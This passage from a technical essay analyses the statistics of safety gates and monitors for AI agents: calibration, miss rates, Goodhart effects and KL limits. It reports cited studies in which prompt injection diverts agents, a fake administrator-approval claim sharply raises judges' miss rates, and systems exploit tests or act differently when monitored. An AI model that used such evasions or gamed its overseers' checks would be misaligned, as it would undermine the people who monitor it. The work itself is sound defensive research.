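Score A suits an operator who can tolerate few false blocks, and score B suits one who can tolerate few misses.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports an extreme case, though its score came from a detector trained on an agent's internal activations rather than from a distance. After the agent read a tool result containing planted instructions, the detector predicted whether the agent would carry them out. Its AUROC was 0.92 over single attempts. Gao then used separate calibration data to set a threshold, aiming to limit false alarms to 5% of cases. At that threshold, the detector caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions at least once.

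Part of the gap comes from how false alarms are counted. Gao ran each case ten times and counted an alarm on any safe attempt as a false alarm for the whole case. If a detector raises false alarms on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will raise at least one in 40% of cases with ten safe attempts. To keep the rate per case at 5%, it can raise false alarms on only about 0.5% of attempts, and an AUROC is very little help in predicting performance at such a strict setting.

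A gate that checks every step of a job has the same problem. At ILION's false-block rate, a harmless 20-step job would have about an 81% chance of being blocked at least once, assuming errors are independent.

### Calibrating on known violations

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that meets a stated miss rate, without assuming anything about the shape of the score's distribution. For a score that is higher for worse actions, Ray's version has four steps:

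1. Collect n labelled violations and score each one.
2. Choose the tolerable miss rate, a.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and calculate k, the whole-number part of (n + 1)a.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score and block any action that scores at least that much. If k is 0, block everything.

With 39 violations and a target of 5%, k is 40 × 0.05 = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. A new violation that differs from the other 39 only by chance is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined order. The gate misses it only if it takes one of the two lowest places, and the probability of that is 2/40, or 5%.

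The calibration violations and the deployment violations must therefore be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This is doubtful if the designer wrote the calibration violations and attackers will write the deployment ones. Ray tested a simple attack that added a short claim of administrator approval to the text read by 11 language-model judges. At a fixed threshold, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges. One judge went from missing 23% of violations to missing 80%.

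Exchangeability can fail even when the attack doesn't change. Gao set thresholds to limit false alarms to 10%, but the main detectors had false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20% on test cases from the same benchmark and agent as the calibration cases. One detector raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases. Gao calculates that the probability of a result at least that bad would be below 0.2% if the calibration and test cases were exchangeable.

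Calibrating on violations also does not limit false blocks. A useless score can meet any miss-rate target if the gate blocks nearly everything. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the score matters, using calibration that limits false alarms instead of misses. The researchers monitored a small language model as it solved mathematics problems. With false alarms limited to about 30%, a verifier trained to check each step caught more than 90% of wrong solutions. A score that needs less computation, based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, caught about half.

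The operator also has to choose the right quantity to limit. *CORA* (2026), a gate for agents that operate mobile apps, limits the share of all actions that are harmful and carried out, for example to 1%. If only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a gate that allows everything meets that limit. That gate would fail a limit on the miss rate, because it misses every harmful action.

### The least number of violations

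The gate blocks everything unless k is at least 1, so (n + 1)a must be at least 1. This gives the minimum number of labelled violations:

n ≥ 1/a − 1

Setting the threshold for a miss rate of 5% takes at least 19 violations. If the operator wants at most a 5% chance of missing a violation anywhere in a 20-step job, Ray divides the 5% by 20 to get a target of 0.25% for each step. This is safe because the chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step. Meeting the 0.25% target takes at least 399 violations.

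These minimums keep the miss rate at the target on average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn, but the threshold from one particular set can have a higher miss rate. With 19 violations and the threshold set at their lowest score, there is a 38% chance (0.95 to the power of 19) that the true miss rate exceeds 5%. Schirmer and colleagues therefore distinguish this average guarantee from a stronger one that holds for all but a small share of calibration sets.

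The stronger guarantee limits the chance that the true miss rate exceeds a chosen fraction a. The miss rate can exceed a only if none of the n calibration violations came from the lowest-scoring fraction a of all violations. The probability of this is (1 − a)ⁿ, which must be at most 0.05 for 95% confidence. Gao uses the same inequality for false alarms, with n counting safe cases instead of violations.

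| Tolerated miss rate | Least violations, average guarantee | Least violations, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.25% | 399 | 1,197 |

With these minimum numbers, the lowest-scoring violation alone sets the threshold. A single mislabelled case could make the gate block most acceptable actions, so a sensible builder would collect several times as many cases.

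Ray also shows that treating each whole job as one case avoids dividing the target by the number of steps. A 5% target then needs at least 19 jobs, but whole jobs must be exchangeable with those in deployment. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also calibrates on whole runs. It combines the step scores into one number, 1 − Π(1 − sⱼ), where sⱼ is the score of step j and Π means the product over all steps. Twenty steps that each score 0.05 give 0.64, so a long run of slightly unusual steps scores higher than a short run with one step at 0.60. This makes sense if each score is an independent probability of failure, but with a cosine distance it could mostly add a penalty for length.

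Real violations are hard to collect when they are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an operator would have to label about 59,000 actions to find 59 violations, and about 399,000 to find 399. Labelling only the blocked actions would not be enough, because it would leave out the violations that were allowed. Staged attacks are much easier to collect, but they may not be exchangeable with real ones.

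Methods that model an agent's behaviour also need data. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 recorded runs, but they calculate that the formal guarantee on ProbGuard's estimates would require between 185 and 1,016 for driving and between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks.

### Ray's test of 23 judges

Ray's main calibration test shows what happens with too few violations. It used 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals, which counted as violations. Ray had 23 judges, mostly general language models, score each instruction for risk. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Ray then split the instructions in half 500 times, setting each judge's threshold on one half and testing it on the other.

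At a target miss rate of 5%, every threshold blocked everything, because half of the 35 violations is only 17 or 18, below the minimum of 19. With 18 violations, (18 + 1) × 0.05 is 0.95, which rounds down to k = 0. The result would have been the same for a perfect judge, so Ray is right to call it vacuous.

At a target of 10%, k is 1, so the lowest-scoring violation in each half set the threshold. Ray used this method for the judge Gemma-2-9B, whose gate blocked 78% of acceptable instructions (95% interval 66% to 90%) and missed only 1% of violations. The small sample probably accounts for some of those false blocks, because the gate missed far fewer violations than the 10% the target allowed.

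However, using more violations to set the threshold doesn't make a mediocre score a good gate. Ray also tested eight judges on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. At the same 10% target, the judges blocked 32% to 84% of the harmless tasks, and Gemma blocked 42%.

A low observed miss rate isn't enough to show that a gate meets its target. On AgentDojo with a target of 20%, Gemma missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%. Ray tested 92 combinations of judge and target. The gate blocked everything in 24 of them, and the upper limit was within the target in only 26. In the other 42, the observed miss rate met the target but the upper limit did not.

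The labels may also make the judges look worse than they are. The labels record whether an instruction came from a user or an attacker, but the judges saw only its text. An attacker's goal is unauthorised but can sound harmless, so a judge asked about risk could reasonably give it a low score.

When there are too few safe cases for calibration, a rule that limits false alarms prevents the detector from raising any alarms. One of Gao's tests had only 23 such cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the rule set an infinite threshold. Gao reports this as an abstention instead of claiming a false-alarm rate of zero.

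### When a trial finds no harm

An operator may run a gate for a while, see no harm and conclude that it works. If the true rate of harm is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, makes this chance equal to 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution for small p is

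p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 harmless trials, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. Jeong and colleagues' gate accepted about 200 reactor forecasts and none failed, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Gao's detector caught none of 38 cases, so its true catch rate could be as high as about 8%.

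For rare and severe harm, the number of trials needed quickly becomes impractical. Showing that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in a million actions takes about 3 million harmless trials. Even at that rate, a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would expect one harmful action every ten days. If each harmful action costs 10 million dollars, a clean record over 3,000 trials can't rule out an expected loss of 10,000 dollars per action.

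A clean record also doesn't show that the gate prevented anything. If 1 action in 100,000 is harmful, an operator with no gate has a 97% chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 actions. Running the same few tasks repeatedly weakens the evidence further, because the trials are no longer independent.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer trials

Several methods published in 2026 estimate how often a language model produces a rare output without waiting for it to occur naturally. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes importance sampling, in which researchers draw outputs from an altered distribution that makes the failure common. They weight each output by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered distribution produces failures in 100 of 1,000 samples, and each failure was 10,000 times less likely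 under the original. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would take about 100,000 outputs to produce one failure.

The altered distribution has to cover the important ways of failing, or the estimate will usually be too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns about a version that searches for inputs that trigger the failure. For the rarest targets it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero, which an operator could mistake for safety. This version also requires the exact probability of each input.

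*Estimating Rare Events* splits the rare event into stages, each defined by a higher level of some score. If one output in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of those reaches the next, six stages give a probability of 1 in a million. A few hundred samples per stage could then replace millions. The method is meant for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal representations to guide sampling, periodically shifting it towards partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in the failure. The method needs no additional trained model, and they report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

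Methods of this kind save samples only if the score guiding the search rises as a run approaches failure. A deviation score could be used for this, but if harmful actions look routine, it would steer the search toward the wrong cases. The methods also need an automatic test for whether the failure occurred, and prompts that resemble those in deployment. They could help estimate how often an agent proposes a forbidden transfer that the gate would allow, but not how often attackers will turn up or how much damage the transfer would do.

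### What a gate's report should state

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reporting on gates. A report should state:

- the policy that the gate enforces, the facts it can check exactly and the records it trusts;
- the target miss rate and false-block rate, and not just the AUROC;
- whether the agent can see that the gate has blocked it, with paired runs that would reveal any change in its behaviour;
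- where the calibration cases came from, why they should be exchangeable with deployment cases, and how much an attacker could raise the miss rate by changing what the gate reads.

The list should also include the base rate and the number of labelled violations. A buyer needs the base rate to work out how many blocks will be mistakes, and the number of violations to tell whether the data could support the stated miss rate.

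## What happens to the score when a system is selected or trained to pass it?

When a system is selected or trained to pass the gate, a low score usually becomes a weaker sign of low harm, and sometimes it becomes a sign of greater harm. In tests on recorded actions, nobody chose the actions for their scores. But if a developer keeps the version of an agent that the gate blocks least, or training rewards an agent for getting past the gate, low scores become common for reasons other than safety. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes, which is now known as Goodhart's law.

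### Four ways for the link to fail

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The billing agent that exports monthly statements to clients could show all four.

The regressional effect occurs whenever score and harm are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone. If the billing agent writes a hundred plans and carries out the one with the lowest score, that plan's score is probably low partly because of how the plan happens to be worded.

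In the extremal effect, the correlation holds over the ordinary range but not outside it. Actions close to the reference were harmless in past runs. But an agent pushed to score 0 at every step might send thousands of statements a day and do nothing else, and the cosine distance would stay at 0 because it ignores quantity. Past runs include no such case, so they provide no evidence of how it would affect the clients.

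In the causal effect, score and harm are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other. Suppose most harmful runs involved an unusual mix of tools. Training the agent to use familiar tools would lower its scores but might leave the cause of the harm untouched.

The adversarial effect requires someone with a different goal, such as an outsider who wants the clients' records and steers the agent towards exports that the gate allows.

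The remedies differ too. *Embedded Agency* considers the regressional effect the easiest to beat, because ordinary Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Old data can't correct for the extremal effect, because they don't cover the range where it appears. When a score fails, it is also hard to tell which effect is responsible. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call the four categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" and want evidence of the mechanism itself before anyone applies a label.

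### How much of a low score is luck?

The regressional effect can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose that

score = harm + error

where harm and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero is the harm of an average action, and negative values are better than average. An agent generates 100 candidate actions and carries out the one with the lowest score.

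The lowest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about −2.51 on average. The score's standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, so the winner's expected score is about −3.55. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the harm behind it, which with means of zero is

E[harm | score = s] = s × Var(harm) / (Var(harm) + Var(error))

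With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected harm is −1.77, which is better than average but only half as far below average as its score. The other half of the low score is favourable error.

| Candidates | Score used to choose | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Error variance 1 | −3.55 | −1.77 |
| 10,000 | Error variance 1 | −5.45 | −2.72 |
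| 100 | Error variance 9 | −7.93 | −0.79 |
| 100 | Average of four scores, independent errors | −2.80 | −2.24 |
| 100 | Average of four scores, errors correlated at 0.5 | −3.20 | −1.97 |

With the noisiest score, in the third row, the selected agent scores lowest but the improvement is smallest. A developer who compares two gates by how low their selected agents score would therefore prefer the worse gate.

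One remedy is a second score that plays no part in the choice. If its error is independent of the first score's error, it will average −1.77 on the winner, the correct value. Two scores built on the same text embedding wouldn't meet that condition. The remedy also works only while nobody selects on the second score. A developer who discards each winner that does badly on it and then tries again is selecting on both.

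Averaging several measures also helps, as the last two rows show, but much less when the errors are correlated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) suggests that combining measures might be key to weakening Goodhart effects, but leaves the method to future work.

### When large errors are not rare enough

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. If the errors are heavy-tailed, extreme values are much more common, and selecting on the score can stop helping altogether.

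Suppose half of all actions are safe, with harm −1, and half are harmful, with harm +1. The error lowers each action's score by an amount e, and the probability that e exceeds x is 1/x² for any x of at least 1. A gate allows actions that score below −t, where t is at least 2. A safe action passes if e is above t − 1, and a harmful one passes if e is above t + 1. Among the allowed actions,

share that are safe = (t + 1)² / ((t + 1)² + (t − 1)²)

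The last column shows what a gate with normal errors of variance 1 would achieve if it allowed the same share of actions.

| Gate allows scores below | Share of actions allowed | Safe, heavy-tailed error | Safe, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 56% | 90% | 80% |
| −3 | 16% | 80% | 98% |
| −10 | 1% | 60% | 99.9% |
| −100 | 0.01% | 51% | 99.99% |

If harmful actions are getting through, making the gate stricter helps when the score's errors are normally distributed, but when they are heavy-tailed, it makes the allowed actions more dangerous, until they are hardly safer than actions picked at random. This is because almost every extremely low score results from an enormous error, and enormous errors affect safe and harmful actions alike.

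Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to its level without selection as the selection threshold gets ever stricter. They also prove that if the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

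To see which case applies to real scores, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict how much people will like a piece of text. They looked at the scores of 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most results pointed to light tails, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

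A cosine distance can't have a heavy tail, because it always lies between 0 and 2. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, point out that when the goal has a long tail and the measure doesn't, the discrepancy between them also has a long tail. For example, two misdirected emails might both score 0.1, although one costs nothing and the other costs millions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this part of their argument speculative, because their theorems require the goal and the discrepancy to be independent, and in this case they probably wouldn't be.

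### Benign, weak and strong effects

El-Mhamdi and his co-authors classify Goodhart effects by what happens to the goal as selection on the measure becomes extreme. For a gate, the goal would be low harm and the measure would be a low score.

| Goal | Error | As selection gets stricter | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, with smaller variance | The goal keeps improving, but its correlation with the measure among the selected cases falls to 0 | Benign |
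| Bounded | Exponential, independent | The goal improves, then levels off | Weak |
| Bounded | Power law, independent | The goal improves, then falls back to its unselected average | Strong (2024), weak (2025) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | The measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal | None |
| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, and largest where the goal is worst | The goal falls to its minimum | Strong |

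The third row has two names because the definition of "strong" changed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an effect strong when the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the word only when the goal moves towards its worst possible value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the case of normally distributed goal and error stays benign even if the two are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error. Otherwise, a large error that ran strongly against the goal could make the measure point the wrong way from the start, which an ordinary test would reveal.

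The last row is the worrying one for gates because their errors are not independent of harm. A harmful action that closely resembles routine work has a large error precisely because it is harmful. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of this kind, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the level of the measure and a larger b means a thinner tail. At m = 10, raising b from 3 to 5 makes the expected goal a hundred times smaller. Thinner tails therefore make the outcome worse here, although they help when errors are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of the goal, yet maximising the measure makes the expected goal infinitely bad.

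Even a high correlation between measure and goal offers limited protection. When the error is heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is about half of the candidates. Lowering it to 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is a rough guide for bounded goals. In their example where both the goal and the error follow power laws, selection becomes harmful only when it is much stricter.

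El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms that differed in how much they adjusted after each piece of user feedback. The measure was an estimate of a simulated user's satisfaction that understated how much past recommendations shift the user's tastes. Across all the algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the algorithm that did best on the measure had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available was 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and they don't offer it as compelling evidence about real systems.

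### What happened when researchers optimised a learned score

In the standard experiment, from 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, who are expensive, and called its output the gold score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one the smaller model scored highest. As optimisation increased, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

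They fitted curves to the gold score R, using d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it disappears. For best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. The divergence, d², is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, and every candidate after that lowers the gold score on average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 candidates and then checked it with 60,000, so the curve was a prediction beyond the data used to choose it.

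Larger reward models trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. This is discouraging for anyone building a gate from a few dozen labelled violations.

The regressional effect alone can't explain the fall, because it would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks their assumptions or another Goodhart effect is present. Kwa and colleagues later found light tails in the reward models they tested. If reward errors are usually light-tailed, heavy tails are a less likely cause of the fall, and dependence between error and quality is a more likely one. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors are probably not independent. This evidence is only suggestive, because their reward models were different from those Gao and colleagues used.

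An obvious remedy is to stop the optimisation near the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They could find the peak because they had a gold score for every answer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That seems too strong for a laboratory with a gold score and fitted curves, but it does apply to an operator who has a deviation score and no record of harm. Such an operator would see the number of blocked actions fall steadily throughout training, both before and after harm began to rise.

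Gao and colleagues' gold score was a model's rating of chat answers, so the experiment shows that overoptimisation happens in language models but not how soon it would affect a gate on actions. More recent evidence comes from individual cases, such as those in a report by METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite the report's account of systems that exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of completing the task, but they stress that such cases don't show how common the behaviour is. Researchers also study whether models behave differently when monitored. If models do, a clean record under a gate is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

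### Why a gate differs from a target

In these experiments the score was a target, so every improvement in it counted. An agent behind a gate with a threshold of 0.4, however, gains nothing by scoring 0.1 instead of 0.39, because both actions pass. It chooses between them on other grounds, so selection or training favors whichever passing actions bring the most reward.

The hypothetical gate from the introduction screened 1,000 possible actions, 20 of them harmful. It allowed 936, including 5 harmful ones. Suppose those five have the highest reward, perhaps because breaking a rule saves work. The agent samples some of the allowed actions at random and takes the one with the highest reward.

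| Allowed actions the agent considers | Chance that it takes a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 43% |
| All 936 | 100% |

The gate's miss rate over the 1,000 possible actions is 25% in every row. A test on randomly sampled actions would describe the first row but provide no information about the last.

The first row is the mild case. Kwa and colleagues note that selection by a threshold could describe an agent that chooses at random among acceptable actions. Expected harm then depends only on the average harm of the actions the gate allows, which the operator can estimate from ordinary test data. The same is true of an agent that searches hard, if reward is unrelated to harm among the allowed actions. Using the score as a gate is also less risky than using it as a target, because nobody is pushing the score to extremes outside the test data.

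When more harmful actions earn more reward, using the score as a gate can lead to worse behaviour than using it as a target. An agent that minimised its distance from the role of reading and writing records would only read and write records. An agent that only had to stay below 0.4 could also export records to an outsider if that earned more reward, since the combination of reading, writing and exporting scored 0.29 in the earlier example.

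A gate can also become a target unintentionally, when a developer compares versions of an agent by how rarely the gate blocks them or adds only passing runs to the reference. In the second case, the reference gradually moves towards whatever the gate already allows.

The table also suggests that a more capable agent puts more pressure on the same gate, because it can search through more options. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more extreme version for agents that maximise a fixed, imperfect objective based on outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe results from the agent's competence. In their example, a coding agent acting at random on an energy grid's software would cause only minor problems, because even getting a change accepted takes skill. They also prove that limiting capability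 by the right amount makes the results both safe and valuable.

Gao and colleagues' data don't show this pattern. Their model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as their model with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both. But they compared only two sizes, and neither model was searching for actions in the world.

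Since the theory and this experiment disagree, it is more cautious to revalidate a gate whenever the model behind the agent changes. That takes a lot of work, because the new model's violations may not resemble the old model's, so each validation may need a new set of labelled cases. If a provider updates its model every few months, each validation could become obsolete soon after it is finished.

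### Ray's agents behind a working gate

Ray ran the same agent with and without a gate, with 949 episodes per condition, so the results include the agent's reactions to blocks. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter language model, worked through office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while instructions planted in its tool results tried to divert it. Before each tool call, a judge model rated the risk, and the gate dropped any call rated at or above the threshold. The judges rated risk directly instead of measuring distance from a reference, but the agent's reactions to blocks raise the same problem for both kinds of score.

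| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most of the attacks, but it did so by blocking nearly four calls in five. The larger judge's reduction in successful attacks could be due to chance (p = 0.09). In the 560 office episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so the smaller judge had none to prevent. It still blocked 85% of calls there and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

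Ray didn't test a gate that blocked calls at random. If an attack needs one particular call and the agent doesn't retry it, blocking 78% of calls at random would leave about 10 of the 45 attacks. If an attack needs two such calls, about 2 attacks would remain. The fall to 4 attacks is therefore poor evidence that the judge could recognise attacks. Task completion is better evidence, because it fell by less than a third, and random blocking at that rate would probably have made more tasks fail.

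Good results on static tests didn't carry over either. Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.813 when it rated instructions, but it didn't significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried on the banking and messaging tasks. At the strictest threshold on banking tasks, it blocked 35% of calls, attacks fell from 12 to 9, and task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

Ray then repeated the three sets of tasks in which attacks could succeed and matched each episode run with a gate to the same episode run without it, giving 389 pairs for each gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. According to Ray, a block can send the agent down a different path, into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. If so, the larger judge's gate caused about three-quarters as many successful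 attacks as it prevented.

The attacks that occurred only with the gate on are weaker evidence of this feedback than Ray takes them to be, because the runs weren't fully repeatable. On the same tasks, 45 attacks succeeded against the ungated agent in the first run and 38 in the second. Against the agent gated by the smaller judge, 4 succeeded in the first run and 9 in the second. Some of those 5 and 22 attacks may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. Running the ungated agent twice and counting the pairs with different outcomes would show how many to expect by chance.

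### Why records without a gate can't reveal this

Ray's mathematical argument doesn't depend on those counts. It compares two imaginary agents that each act at most twice. The first action is a violation with probability q, and every action gets the same score, so the gate can't use the score to tell violations from harmless actions. If the gate allows the first action, the second is harmless for both agents. If the gate blocks it, agent A does nothing harmful afterwards, while agent B proposes a new violation with probability p.

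Without a gate, nobody blocks the first action, so the two agents' records look exactly alike, but the agents need different gates. To prevent every violation by A, the operator must block its first action, which stops an acceptable action with probability 1 − q. For B, the operator must block both actions, which stops (1 − q) + (1 − p) acceptable actions on average. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the expected number of acceptable actions blocked is 0.9 for A and 1.4 for B. Any method that relies only on ungated records and scores receives the same data in both cases, so it must give the same answer for both agents, and that answer is wrong for at least one.

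The mistake can even make a violation more likely. Suppose the operator assumes that the agent is A and blocks only the first action. If the agent is really B, the gate raises the chance of a violation from 10% to 50%.

The operator can learn how the agent responds to a block only by blocking some of its actions and observing what it does next. Data collected without the gate doesn't include those responses, so collecting more of it won't help. The operator can run this test safely in a simulation, but only if the agent responds there as it would in deployment.

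Knowing how an agent responds to being blocked also allows a better gate. In another of Ray's examples, a blocked agent makes a second proposal that always has the same low score. This proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked action scored high, but 2% if it scored low. With violations limited to 5% of episodes, the best gate that uses the earlier score blocks an average of 0.55 acceptable actions per episode, compared with 1.14 for the best gate that applies one fixed threshold to each action separately.

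## Can a limit on deviation rule out harm?

A limit on deviation can rule out a harmful action completely if the trusted system would never take it. If the trusted system might take it very occasionally, the limit still bounds its probability, but usually at a level far too high to be reassuring. The idea is attractive because it promises a way round Goodhart effects. If every policy within some distance of a safe one were also safe, an agent could search as hard as it liked without finding a dangerous one. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.)

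### What a KL budget guarantees

Suppose a trusted policy takes a catastrophic action with probability q, and training raises that probability to p. The smallest KL divergence from the trusted policy at which this can happen is

D = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

A budget for D, in nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), therefore sets a ceiling on p. If q is one in a million, the ceilings are:

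| Budget (nats) | Highest possible probability of the catastrophic action |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

A budget of 0.1 nats would let the catastrophic action become about 12,000 times as likely. Keeping the action within ten times its original probability would take a budget of about 0.000014 nats, which leaves training almost no room to change anything. That budget would forbid even the harmless change in the introduction, where the agent archived files 15% of the time instead of 5%, because that change had a divergence of about 0.07 nats.

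Making the trusted policy safer helps surprisingly little. If its probability of a harmful action, q, is one in a billion, a limit of 0.1 nats still allows the new policy a probability, p, of about 0.7%. The limit rules out the action only when q is zero, because any p above zero then makes the divergence infinite. A designer can make q zero for some actions by removing a tool, but a language model gives nearly every sequence of words some small probability.

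Training often sets a price on divergence instead of a budget, and a price guarantees less. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

new probability of y ∝ trusted probability of y × exp(reward of y / β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and an action with a trusted probability of one in a million has a reward 1 higher than every alternative. Its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which gives it a probability of 2.2%. With the same β, a reward 2 higher than every alternative outweighs the penalty for deviation and gives the action a probability of 99.8%.

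The risk that a limit allows also depends on whether it covers each step, a whole job or a whole deployment. Suppose the trusted policy has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the catastrophic action at each step of a 20-step job. If the limit is 0.1 nats for the whole job, the chance of at least one catastrophe can reach 1.7%. If it is 0.1 nats for each step, the chance can reach 21%, and in a 400-step job it can exceed 99%. A single limit for a whole deployment is much stricter, but every useful change in the agent's behaviour also counts towards it.

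### When enormous rewards cost almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards have heavy tails, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high expected reward within any KL budget, however small. They build a policy that makes extremely high rewards slightly more common and otherwise copies the trusted policy.

For example, suppose that under the trusted policy the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x of at least 1, so the average reward is 2. Under the new policy, the reward exceeds a chosen cut-off t with probability 10/t.

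| Cut-off | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 22 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 22 |

The expected reward is eleven times the original in every row, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If rewards that large come from errors in the reward model, the new policy is no more useful than the old one. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, but they mean only that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes damage.

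The theorem is more troubling when applied to damage itself. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small divergence can move the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly, so a tight KL limit does bound average damage if damage is light-tailed under the trusted policy. But they point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed. If the last column of the table were dollars lost, the new policy would lose eleven times as much on average at a divergence of 0.00015.

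An agent would still have to find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues searched for sequences of words that an open reward model scored very highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable under the language model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would deviate from that model by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They found no sign that today's reward models are vulnerable in this way, though they couldn't search every sequence.

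A bounded reward prevents the problem but can create another. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent whose profits and losses stop counting beyond some size has no reason to avoid a huge loss.

### When the reference is only an imitation

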